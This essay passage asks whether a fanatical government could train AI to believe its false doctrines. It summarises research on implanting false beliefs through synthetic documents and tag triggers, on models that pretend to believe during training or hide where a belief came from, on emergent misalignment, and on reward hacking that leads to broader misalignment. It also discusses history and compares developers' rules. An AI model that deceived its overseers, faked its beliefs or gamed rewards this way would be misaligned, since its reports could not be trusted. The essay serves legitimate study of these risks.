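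More plausible falsehoods held better. Invented versions of recent events held best. One was the claim that Kansas voters had narrowly removed abortion protections in 2022, when they had voted to keep them. Subtle technical errors also held fairly well, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge did not hold reliably. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (the true law uses the square) applied the false law to physics problems, yet it could identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Stricter probes, built specifically to find implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

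There is little evidence so far that more capable AIs are better at detecting the deception. Larger models believed the falsehoods at least as firmly as smaller ones. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference, and it rarely changed position partway through. Even labeling each document as fake at the top had little effect, except on the most absurd claims. But these models were from 2025 or earlier, and nobody had trained them to question their own beliefs. Models with that training might do better.

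Training failed when Slocum and colleagues told the model that the claims were false and that it must pretend otherwise. The model played along during training, but it no longer believed the claims once the researchers removed the instruction. A government that teaches its AI to act like a believer may therefore get an AI that only pretends to believe.

Contrary evidence could also weaken the trained models' false beliefs. Pointing out contradictions had little effect, but belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed, accurate account. False search results misled the untrained model in much the same way, so this doesn't show that true accounts are more persuasive than false ones. But to keep its AI believing a false doctrine, a government would still have to control what the AI reads as well as what it learned in training.

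Money would not be much of an obstacle. The documents for each falsehood cost about $80 to generate.

### Which doctrines would hold?

These results suggest that a government would find it easiest to implant the claims it most needs from week to week. "The minority poisoned the wells in the eastern district last month" resembles the invented recent events, which held up so well as implanted beliefs. Nothing in the model's training data contradicts it, and such things have occasionally happened. Nazi race theory is more like the false law of gravity, since it conflicts with a great deal of genetics and medicine that the model has also learned. An AI trained on it might repeat it fluently in a speech and still find the mistakes in a textbook that taught it.

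But Slocum and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to moral beliefs or to whole belief systems, such as a doctrine. A large set of falsehoods could be harder to dislodge because they support one another, or easier because they give the model more contradictions to detect.

There is some evidence that training a model on documents can instil values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents to make it reason more compassionately about animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on example answers, and the effect survived later training better. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on documents about the values it wants them to have. A government could use the same technique to teach a model that saboteurs deserve to die, and so supply the value premise along with the factual one.

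### A belief with a switch

Wang's method needs a new round of training for each set of falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever they wrote in a special tag at the start of the prompt. They trained Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented facts, and put each fact in the tag before its documents. Then they put a new falsehood in the tag and asked the model about it.

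Before training, the model acted on the falsehood without mentioning the tag in 9% of its answers to simple questions. After training on ten thousand facts, it did so in 86%. It sometimes invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as out of date. Readings of its internal activity showed no sign that it was marking the claim as false. With the training settings that Sutradhar and Roger chose, the belief appeared only when the fact was in the tag.

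The belief was weaker than one trained in the ordinary way, and the model often gave it up when a user insisted that it was wrong. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, but they warn that the model may only have learned to hide where the fact came from. They built the method for safety tests, in which a model might need to believe, for example, that nobody is testing it. They do not recommend using it on models in public use.

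A fanatical government could also leave the doctrine in the tag when the AI talks to the ruler and remove it when the AI designs a missile. The training did not noticeably lower the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, so the AI might be almost as useful to the government's engineers as it was before.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that a model trained with the older method, on documents about a single false fact, became worse at telling real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. The model with the tag kept most of that ability. An AI that can't reliably tell which companies exist would give poor advice about the world economy, even if it still did well on mathematics tests.

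### What else changes in the model

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the users in the examples asked for flawed code to teach a class on computer security, so the model seems to have learned something about what sort of character would write the code.

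Later that year, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ninety harmless details that matched Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner, and the model took on Hitler's persona. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century and described the telegraph as a recent invention.

A government that trained its AI to accuse a minority of sabotage might therefore find it accusing other people too, including the ruler's relatives, because the model could infer that it is the kind of speaker who makes such accusations. Some governments would be happy with that. But in these experiments the models also became more willing to deceive and harm the people they were talking to, and a ruler who used such an AI would face the same risk.

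Jose and Stastny (2026) show in *Shallow Beliefs* that a model can pass every interview about an implanted belief and the belief can still fail later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats on its training tasks, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Models that learn to cheat can become broadly misaligned, apparently because they associate cheating with being bad. So Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents in which such cheating was acceptable and helped developers find faults.

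The model then spoke well of cheating, defended it in debates, and even approved of its own cheating when the researchers showed it examples. By the standards of *Believe It or Not*, it had largely accepted the idea. But when the researchers later trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Models that had seen them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the researchers' misalignment scale, and the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Briefly telling the model during this training that cheating was fine prevented most of the harm.

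Documents did steer the model predictably when they linked cheating to particular ethical views it had not previously associated with cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, the method can add new associations but has unpredictable effects when used to override old ones. A government with a murderous doctrine would need to override old ones, because any large model has been trained on thousands of accounts of regimes that killed imaginary saboteurs, nearly all of them disapproving. An AI trained to approve of such killings could pass the government's tests and then change in unexpected ways during the next round of training.

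Implanted beliefs may also be fairly easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI investigator was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of a model's fine-tuning when it could compare the model's internal activity before and after the training than when it could only ask the model questions. A foreign laboratory with both versions of the model might discover exactly what the government had taught the model.

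### Would a regime with a deluded AI lose?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that regimes are at a competitive disadvantage if they require their AIs to share their doctrine. If so, a fanatical government must either fall behind or let its AI learn the truth, and false doctrines should gradually disappear from powerful AI systems even if no fanatic changes his mind.

A false belief puts a government at this kind of disadvantage only if it affects something that rivals compete over. A belief about who goes to heaven, for example, doesn't affect the path of a missile. A false doctrine can also have advantages. The same essay lists poor reasoning as a handicap of fanatical movements, but lists their devoted followers and willingness to use extreme measures as strengths. Competition also takes time to have an effect, and a regime that had already conquered its rivals would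 no longer face any competition.

The essay's own reply is that an AI might compartmentalise, affirming the doctrine to its master and reasoning from evidence everywhere else. The model with the tag shows that developers can already build a crude version of this. More ordinary training may also allow it, since *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that training falsehoods into a small Llama model left its unrelated beliefs largely stable.

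### Lysenko's wheat and Stalin's bomb

The Soviet Union tried both approaches. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, denied that genes exist and taught that plants could pass on traits they acquired from their surroundings. The secret police arrested his most distinguished critic, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and many biologists lost their jobs.

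This did practical harm. Lysenko opposed the breeding method behind the hybrid maize that had raised American yields, and the Soviet Union did not widely adopt such maize until the mid-1950s. He believed that plants of the same species do not compete with one another, so he had foresters plant oaks in dense clusters, where a great many died. Chinese officials applied the same idea to grain during the Great Leap Forward and ruined crops by sowing them too thickly. But Lysenko is not to blame for the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which came before he had much power. No one can neatly separate the harm he did from the harm done by collective farming.

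Soviet philosophers and some physicists planned a conference for March 1949 to condemn "idealism" in relativity and quantum mechanics, but the authorities cancelled it shortly beforehand. The historian David Holloway recounts the best-known explanation in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic project, asked its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, whether the theories really were idealist. Kurchatov replied that without them there could be no bomb. Stalin then supposedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, adding that they could always shoot them later. The story depends on later recollections, and some historians doubt that the bomb was the reason for the cancellation. The physicists kept using both theories and tested a bomb that August.

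Stalin seems to have known that doctrine had limits. When he edited Lysenko's speech in 1948, he wrote "Ha-ha-ha!!! And what about mathematics?" beside a claim that every science depends on class.

A failed bomb would have been obvious, and it would have put Stalin himself in danger. Lysenko could always blame a bad harvest on the weather or his enemies, because harvests depend on many things and local officials lied about their size. He kept control of Soviet genetics until 1965, by which time the country had put a man into orbit and become one of two superpowers. Competition helped to discredit him, but only after decades, and the government that had protected him survived.

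By analogy, a fanatical government with AI would probably keep its doctrine out of weapons design. It would face less pressure to correct false beliefs about farming, and even less to correct those about the treatment of prisoners, where no foreign rival would expose the mistake.

### Did "Jewish physics" cost Hitler the bomb?

The essay's example of a regime harmed by its doctrine is the German nuclear programme, but historians such as Mark Walker have shown that the campaign for a "German physics" had little to do with the failure to build a bomb. Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led the campaign, which sought to rid physics of relativity and much of quantum theory. In 1937 an SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's work.

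Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared Heisenberg in 1938 and advised him to compartmentalise by separating scientific results from the people who had produced them. In November 1940 supporters of "German physics" met their opponents in Munich and largely gave way on relativity and quantum mechanics. The scientists in the uranium project used modern physics throughout. Early in 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would not arrive in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project. The Americans spent about two billion dollars on their own project, and Germany would have found that very hard to match while it was fighting on several fronts and being bombed.

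Nazi doctrine did more damage by driving out physicists than by distorting physics. From 1933 the regime forced Jewish physicists out of their posts, and many of them helped its enemies. In 1940 two of them, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Birmingham that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, which helped persuade the British to take the idea seriously. Hans Bethe, who had lost his post at Tübingen, led the theorists at Los Alamos. The example therefore supports a different version of the competition argument, in which a fanatical regime can drive out the scientists it needs even if its doctrine leaves their science intact. It could lose the people who build its AI in the same way.

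### An AI that must forecast the harvest

We can see how well compartmentalisation might work by imagining a province that normally harvests 100,000 tonnes of grain a year but harvested only 70,000 last year. Drought caused the whole loss, but the government says the minority sabotaged the harvest, and trains its AI to believe this. The AI therefore thinks that sabotage caused the 30,000-tonne loss and that the drought did no harm.

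The government now asks for a forecast of next year's harvest. It is considering whether to arrest the minority, who farm a tenth of the land, and it has nobody to replace them. With or without the doctrine, an AI would know that the harvest would fall by a tenth if nobody worked those fields. An AI with the doctrine also expects the sabotage to end if the minority are arrested and to continue if they are not.

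| Next year | Forecast without the doctrine (tonnes) | Forecast with the doctrine (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Drought, no arrests | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Drought, arrests | 63,000 | 90,000 |
| Normal rain, no arrests | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Normal rain, arrests | 90,000 | 90,000 |

If nothing changes, the false belief doesn't make the forecast less accurate, because the AI still gets the total right despite having the wrong cause. If the rain returns and there are no arrests, its forecast is far too low. If the rain returns after the arrests, its forecast is exactly right, and the government will take this as proof that the minority was guilty.

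The disaster happens when arrests and drought coincide. Suppose the province needs 55,000 tonnes for food and seed, and the government plans to take the rest for the cities. Relying on the doctrine, the government expects a harvest of 90,000 tonnes and takes 35,000. The actual harvest is 63,000, so only 28,000 tonnes remain, about half of what the province needs. With an accurate forecast, the government would have taken 8,000.

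An AI trained to hold the belief would probably make this mistake. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that traders unconsciously place their orders at prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. They then asked it to repair a trading program. Their request didn't mention the sequence, but the model wrote the false theory into the code.

The government could avoid some of the damage by changing how it forecasts. By July a satellite can show how thin the crops are, and an AI can estimate the yield from the pictures without knowing why the crops are thin. Both AIs would then arrive at about 63,000 tonnes. But a government that has to order grain from abroad or set its quotas in the spring can't wait until July.

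The regime could also keep two versions of the AI. The agriculture ministry's version, which would not hold the doctrine, would use the rainfall figures to forecast 63,000 tonnes, and the cities would take only what the province could spare. The ruler's advisor would receive the same figure but explain it using the doctrine. If the harvest was still poor after the arrests, it would tell him that the police had missed some of the saboteurs. He could then feed his people reasonably well and go on persecuting the minority, with more victims each time the rains failed.

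This arrangement works as long as nobody asks the ministry's AI about the arrests themselves. If an official did, it would answer that arresting the minority would lose 7,000 tonnes in a dry year and 10,000 in a normal one, and save nothing. The government would have to forbid the question, so it would get no good advice on the policy its doctrine had produced.

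## Could honest AI weaken a fanatical regime through its followers?

If a government forbids its officials to ask the ministry's AI about the arrests, an official might still ask a foreign AI at home and learn that the minority sabotaged nothing. To persecute a minority, a ruler needs clerks to draw up the lists, police to make the arrests, and neighbours who report people or at least look away. If enough of them stopped believing in the sabotage, they could stop the arrests even if the ruler still believed in it.

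In August 1991, hard-line Soviet leaders tried to seize power and ordered the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day, even though nobody had persuaded its leaders that they were wrong.

Small changes in belief may also have more effect among followers than in a ruler. Conversations with AI have lowered Americans' belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. A ruler whose belief fell that much might still be confident enough to carry on, but the same drop across a hundred thousand policemen could leave some of them too doubtful to shoot. They would have to talk to an honest AI first, though, and then act on their doubts.

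### Doubts that people hide

On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke to a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest to cheer him. People began to boo him on live state television. He fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. Many people in the square had probably disliked him for years, but until then they had mostly seen other people cheering.

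The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly professing a preference one doesn't hold. His *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable can collapse after the opposition appears to grow only slightly. *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this to the fall of communism, arguing that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments had misled themselves and everyone else about whether an uprising could succeed. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran recalled that a few weeks before the February 1917 revolution, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

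Suppose a ruler orders ten policemen to arrest the minority. None of them wants to, but most will refuse openly only if they see enough colleagues refuse. One will refuse whatever the others do. Two will refuse once they see two refusals, and the remaining seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. The first man refuses, nobody joins him, and the other nine make the arrests.

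Now suppose an honest AI convinces one of the men who were waiting for two refusals that the minority is innocent, and he becomes willing to refuse after only one colleague has. He joins the first man, which makes two refusals. The third man then refuses, then the fourth, and so on until all ten have refused. But if the AI had instead persuaded the man who was waiting for nine refusals to act after four, nothing would have changed. The effect of correcting a few followers is therefore very hard to predict, and it could easily be zero.

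An AI could also change what people believe about each other. If all ten policemen learned that their colleagues hated the order too, they might refuse together without anyone changing his mind about the minority. But they wouldn't learn this from private conversations with an AI. Each could become convinced that there was no sabotage and still think the other nine were loyal. An AI would need something like an anonymous survey to show them what their colleagues really thought, and if most people supported the ruler, an honest AI would have to report that too.

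The ruler might also learn about hidden doubts before the doubters learn about each other. If his secret police can read people's conversations with an AI, a policeman who asks the AI whether the minority is really guilty leaves a record of his doubts for them to find.

Preference falsification probably matters most in old regimes, such as communist Romania in the 1980s, where many people have stopped believing. A young fanatical movement has more sincere followers, who would need to hear the facts about the minority before their colleagues' opinions mattered.

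### What Beijing students did with an open internet

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether people look for censored facts when they can get them. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already used tools to bypass China's internet censorship, and gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of the others such a tool free for 18 months. The researchers could see which foreign websites these students visited.

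Access alone changed almost nothing. According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft, only 55% of the students who received just the tool ever activated it, despite repeated reminders, while 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Regular users of the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and almost no time on blocked news sites.

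The researchers also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. They sent newsletters describing the blocked sites for two months, but these had no visible effect. They then ran four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Reading time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week among students who had activated the tool. Reading time stayed up after the payments stopped, and at the end of the experiment about 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep their access.

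Their beliefs changed too. On a scale from 0 to 10, their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower than that of students who had not been reading foreign news. They knew more about censored events and were more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. The effects seemed larger among students who had viewed the government more favourably beforehand, which is encouraging for efforts to reach believers. But Chen and Yang advise caution about this comparison because they tested many subgroups at once. The students were also not fanatics. Before the experiment, about 69% did not say they completely trusted the central government.

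An honest AI that people can use but don't ask about politics might have as little effect as the free tool did. The students weren't especially afraid to read foreign news. Chen and Yang think a more important reason they didn't look was that they expected it to add little to what they already read. A loyal policeman may likewise see no point in asking a foreign AI about a plot his newspapers have described in detail. Advertising the AI might not help much, since the newsletters didn't. As Yang told the American Economic Association for *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), "We need to tell people where to look." The policeman would need some reason to try the AI on a political question.

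An AI has one advantage over a newspaper, which is that people might ask it about practical problems. If a farmer asked why his tomatoes were dying, it could explain that there is a drought. He might then doubt the story about saboteurs, even though he hadn't asked about politics. This could work against a doctrine that makes false claims about everyday matters, such as harvests, but it would work less well against claims about secret meetings.

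Although their beliefs changed, the encouraged students were no more likely than the others to report political activities such as protesting. Their share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad, however, was 13.5 percentage points above the others' 21.1%. If doubters leave a fanatical state, it loses their skills, but the remaining population is more loyal.

The facts also spread slowly. When a student learned about a censored event from foreign news, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang estimated that giving every student free access would raise the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of offshore financial records, by only 3 percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, 98% would know the answer. They assumed the government would not react, though it probably would if a whole generation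 started reading the foreign press.

### Television and contentment in East Germany

The Beijing students mostly used their free access for searching and entertainment, so their political beliefs changed little. In East Germany, foreign entertainment may even have strengthened support for the communist government.

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used a survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter of 1988–89 to compare the Dresden district with seven others. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal hardly reached the Dresden district, which lay far from the transmitters and behind hills. In Dresden 64% never watched it, compared with 2% in the other districts. Kern and Hainmueller compared districts rather than viewers and non-viewers because people who disliked the government might have chosen to watch more. East Germans rarely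 moved house, so few had picked a district for its television.

Watching West German television made East Germans more supportive of the regime. Viewers reported stronger belief in the Marxist-Leninist worldview, stronger attachment to East Germany, and stronger agreement that the government used its power in ways that fitted their views. The increases were around 0.2 points on a four-point scale, or 11–15% by Kern and Hainmueller's calculation. Viewers were also considerably more satisfied with how they could spend their free time, so the researchers concluded that Western entertainment had made life under communism easier to bear.

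Records of applications to leave the country fit this explanation. In the Dresden district, about 6 in every thousand residents applied for exit visas each year in counties without West German television, compared with about 3 in counties with it. Residents of the town of Weissenberg had illegally put up a satellite dish. When the authorities wanted to remove it, the mayor and local party officials objected that people had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the country's leaders legalised most private satellite dishes.

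The survey result depends on Dresden having resembled the other districts in everything that mattered except television. Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual about its living conditions or its 1946 vote, and they got a similar result from an earlier survey that included Greifswald, another town with poor reception. They had no comparable data on older people. The result is still good evidence that people can have access to accurate news every evening and become more supportive of the government it contradicts.

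An honest AI might make people resent a fanatical regime less by helping a family apply for a better flat, keeping a widow company, or writing adventure stories for bored soldiers. A shrewd ruler could therefore tolerate a foreign AI, as long as people mostly used it for such things.

The effect may be different in a crisis. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2019) combined 17,551 ratings of East German state media with records of West German news coverage from 1989. Viewers who could compare the two strongly disapproved of the state's blatant censorship. This doesn't contradict the finding that West German television made people more content, because that finding came from a survey in a quieter period that asked about the regime, not its news. An honest AI might similarly make little difference for years, then discredit the state's news when people urgently want to know what is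 happening in a nearby city.

Disapproval of the news did not necessarily bring people onto the streets. In *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that West German television played an important part in mobilising the 1989 protests. In Dresden, thousands of people clashed with police around the main railway station in early October, when trains carrying refugees to West Germany passed through.

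### The homeschoolers in the year 3000

In a 2025 essay about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that AI could help a community avoid unwelcome facts for centuries. He assumes that people stay in control of AI, that power and wealth remain widely spread, and that no government dictates how much outside opinion people must hear.

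Today, parents who want to shield their children from outside ideas have to check every book and find like-minded neighbours, and their children may later struggle to get jobs. In Shlegeris's scenario, an AI could write ten thousand novels that suit the parents' values, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. Nobody would need a job, so isolation would have few drawbacks. If medicine also kept people from dying of old age, the same church elders could still be in charge a thousand years later.

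Shlegeris expects many families to want this, understandably, because the outside world would be full of AIs designed to manipulate them. He also thinks that if an AI told a devout Christian that his faith was unfounded, he would keep his faith and switch to an equally good AI that agreed with him.

One critic in the comments doubted that anybody would sell a chatbot that kept its users from ever talking to an honest one. The critic thought most people would eventually try an honest chatbot out of curiosity or come across one by accident. If it cared about them and thought they were in a bad situation, it would persuade them to stay in touch until it had changed their minds. The critic wasn't very confident of this and thought it might depend on what the law allowed.

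The answer in the thread was that people will want an AI to monitor their conversations with other chatbots anyway, since some of those chatbots will try to defraud them. A filter that blocks swindlers can also block an honest chatbot. This seems technically right. A family could buy the filter to protect against fraud and later set it to block atheists as well.

That leaves curiosity and the law. The Beijing experiment suggests that curiosity is weak, since nearly half the students never used the free access to the uncensored internet that the researchers gave them. It also suggests that a community would have to keep out even small temptations, because quizzes worth a few dollars changed what students read for more than a year.

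Commenters also disagreed about whether AI companies' rules would prevent such isolation. One argued that documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, already require objectivity. Another replied that the rules seem to let parents have an AI teach their children that the Earth is 6,000 years old, and to let community leaders who write the system prompt keep unwelcome information from members. Shlegeris added that American parents can already homeschool their children, and that stopping people from buying AIs that share their beliefs would probably require a ban, which he considers illiberal.

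The homeschoolers are a relatively hopeful case for honest AI. They live in a country whose laws could guarantee every adult access to an honest chatbot, and the adults could leave. A fanatical ruler writes the laws himself, and if his engineers can build a filter, he doesn't need to buy one from a company.

### Blocking foreign models and supplying a domestic one

When Chen and Yang ran their experiment, the Chinese government left some ways around its censorship open, presumably because many businesses needed a connection to the rest of the world. Students could buy a tool to get around the censorship for $25 a month or less. A fanatical government that cared less about trade could close more of these routes. Most people use the leading AI models over the internet, on the developers' computers, so a government can block access by blocking the connection.

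A fanatical regime would have more trouble with models that people can download. A small language model fits on a memory card, runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, and leaves no record with any company. North Koreans have smuggled in South Korean television dramas on such cards for years, despite severe punishments. A smuggled model could answer questions the smugglers hadn't anticipated. But North Korea has also issued phones and tablets that block files without a government signature, and a government could restrict laptops in the same way.

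Supplying a domestic AI could be more effective than blocking foreign ones. China already requires public chatbots to follow an official line. If the state's AI is good at homework, medical questions and love letters, people have less reason to look for another, and they may not notice what it leaves out. Businesses would also need fewer foreign connections, so the government could block those still open at less economic cost.

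The East German ratings suggest how this could go wrong. State news lost approval among people who could check it, so a government would want its AI to be accurate about anything its users can see for themselves. An AI that denied a bread shortage to people queuing for bread would soon lose their trust, but it might keep their trust if it admitted the shortage and blamed the minority for it.

### When a ruler needs fewer people

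Suppose a ruler needs a thousand people for an operation, and each has a 1% chance of refusing. He should expect about ten refusals. If an honest AI raised each person's chance of refusing to 5%, he should expect about fifty, which might start a chain of refusals like the one among the ten policemen. But if AI and robots replace officials and soldiers, the ruler will have fewer followers who could refuse him.

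Now suppose machines do most of the work and the ruler needs only ten engineers. If each has a 1% chance of refusing, there is about a 90% chance that all ten obey (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If the honest AI again raised each person's chance of refusing to 5%, all ten would still obey about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). These figures are invented and assume that the engineers decide independently, but they probably make the ruler's position look worse than it would be, because he can choose ten people far more carefully than a thousand, watch them closely, and decide which AI they may use.

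But each of those ten would have more power than a policeman. An engineer who stopped believing in the sabotage could disable the machines or hand them to a rival. An honest AI might achieve more by reaching one of them than by reaching a hundred policemen, though the ruler would also take the most care to keep it away from them.

The same applies to workers. In August 1980, strikes at the shipyard in Gdańsk and elsewhere forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, because it needed people to work. Strikers could not have threatened it in this way if robots had been building the ships. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil incomes can ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxes, and AI could give other governments a similar income.

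No government can yet replace its army this way, and automation would probably come to some jobs much sooner than others. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees in 1989 and well over 150,000 informers. Language models can already do much of the work of reading letters and summarising telephone calls, while machines that can search a house or guard a prison camp are harder to build. A ruler may therefore still need thousands of people to carry out arrests for some time, but far fewer to find out which of those enforcers have doubts.

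## What would keep an advisor honest, and could its honesty do harm?

As a ruler needs fewer clerks and policemen, more depends on what his AI advisor tells him. One proposal is to get him to accept an honest advisor before he knows what it will say.

### Agreeing to the method first

Nobody yet knows which side capable AI systems will support in many disputes. In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, argues that while people don't know a method's answers, they might agree that it is reliable and deserves weight. Once they know the answers, they have a reason to deny its reliability wherever it contradicts their views. He calls this early ignorance a veil, after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it. Finnveden would like good advisors to exist early, so that people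 can publicly say they trust them before hearing the controversial answers.

The ruler in the earlier example who was 99% sure of his doctrine would expect a fully trusted advisor to agree with him about 94% of the time. The more certain he is, the less he thinks he risks by consulting it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests telling fanatics that if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. This appeals to their certainty instead of asking them to doubt. It is also nearly honest, though "only" is a little too strong because good evidence sometimes misleads.

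The same certainty makes it hard to accept an unwelcome result. In January 1870 John Hampden, an English flat-earther, bet £500 that nobody could show a curve in the surface of a river, canal or lake. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace took the bet and set up markers at equal heights above a straight six-mile stretch of water. Through a telescope, the middle marker appeared higher than it would over a flat surface. The referee awarded Wallace the money. Hampden called the result a fraud, libelled Wallace for years and went to prison for the libel. He also recovered his stake, because English courts would not enforce a bet.

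A ruler can back out more easily than Hampden could. In 1956 Mao invited criticism of the party under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom". By the following spring, some critics were attacking the party's monopoly on power. In June he turned on them, and the party labelled about 550,000 people "rightists" and sent many to labour camps. Historians disagree about whether he had set a trap or had expected milder criticism. If he expected milder criticism, he did what Finnveden predicts and welcomed a method only until he heard its results.

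With an AI, the ruler could avoid openly rejecting the answer by announcing that an enemy had tampered with the system, or by having his engineers feed it different police files until it found a plot. To limit these excuses, someone could ask him to agree beforehand on what evidence would change his mind, how many times the AI may repeat the investigation, and which neutral party will keep an unaltered copy of the AI. This could work on a government whose members watch one another. An absolute ruler might be embarrassed to break the agreement, but nobody could make him keep it.

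The agreement also depends on the advisor's makers not having chosen the answer. Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, warns that people lose their reason to trust an AI once somebody has scripted its conclusion. A charity that built an advisor to deradicalise dictators would give them a good reason to refuse it, even if everything the advisor told them was true.

Forethought suggests that developers could describe their training methods publicly and let outside auditors check them. A government with its own AI laboratory could also repeat some of the training. But a ruler without technical knowledge would have to take his engineers' word for the result, and he may not trust them.

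### When ignoring advice looks like misconduct

If a ruler won't keep his word, perhaps other people could penalize him for ignoring the advisor. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2024, Carl Shulman described AI advisors with public records so good that ignoring them would look like misconduct. Politicians now have a lot of discretion because experts disagree about most important questions and nobody can show who is right. Similarly, a newspaper will fire a reporter for inventing an interview but seldom for quoting selectively, because people disagree about what counts as selective. Shulman thinks careful testing could show which AI systems have better judgment than any human expert. Ignoring such a system would then be about as hard to excuse as inventing an interview.

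His main example is COVID-19. Suppose officials in Wuhan had asked an AI about the first unexplained illnesses, and the AI had been instructed to serve the interests of the Chinese government as a whole. It would have told them to quarantine patients and warn national leaders, and any official who then kept quiet would have ended his own career. If China had stopped travel out of Wuhan in November or December 2019, it might have contained the virus, as countries contained SARS in 2003.

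If the virus had spread anyway, an advisor could have told President Trump that getting a vaccine out sooner would improve his chances of re-election. It would have recommended spending much more on Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, and running challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Politicians are afraid of paying for a vaccine that fails. If one had failed, they could have pointed to the recommendation of a trusted public advisor. If they had ignored the recommendation and people had died, voters would have blamed them.

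Shulman expects AIs built by political opponents to agree on such matters. He suggests that even a chatbot made by conservatives would have told conservatives that avoiding vaccines was killing their own voters. This agreement might help persuade a suspicious ruler, who can easily call a foreign advisor an enemy tool but would have more trouble explaining why the one his own engineers built gives the same answer.

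In the pandemic example, though, the advice serves a goal that the official or president already has, and somebody can punish him for ignoring it. The Wuhan officials answer to Beijing and the president answers to voters, but an absolute ruler answers to nobody in this way. He could even hold everyone below him to Shulman's standard, dismissing any governor who ignored a harvest forecast, and still be free to ignore such forecasts himself.

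The people around a ruler can sometimes remove him. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out as Soviet leader, and *Pravda* soon condemned "hare-brained scheming" and an unwillingness to take account of science. This is close to the misconduct Shulman has in mind. But Khrushchev's colleagues could meet, vote against him and expect to survive, whereas Stalin had killed most of the people who might have tried to remove him.

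Shulman is not very hopeful about such states. He imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AIs weaken people's faith while others strengthen it, and choosing more of the second kind. If the clerics used these AIs too, and competed to look more loyal than one another, they could become more extreme than any of them had intended. Researchers could warn leaders who would rather avoid this, and companies could deny such governments access to their models. He doubts much can be done about a regime already committed to its delusions, and he sees powerful models that anyone can download as an even harder problem.

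### The rules that developers publish

An advisor's honesty also depends on the company that trained it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and character it wants them to have. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. This table compares the two documents as they stood in early 2026.

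| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Claude should basically never lie to people or deceive them, even with white lies or misleading true statements | By default, the model should not lie or withhold important facts, but explicit instructions can override this |
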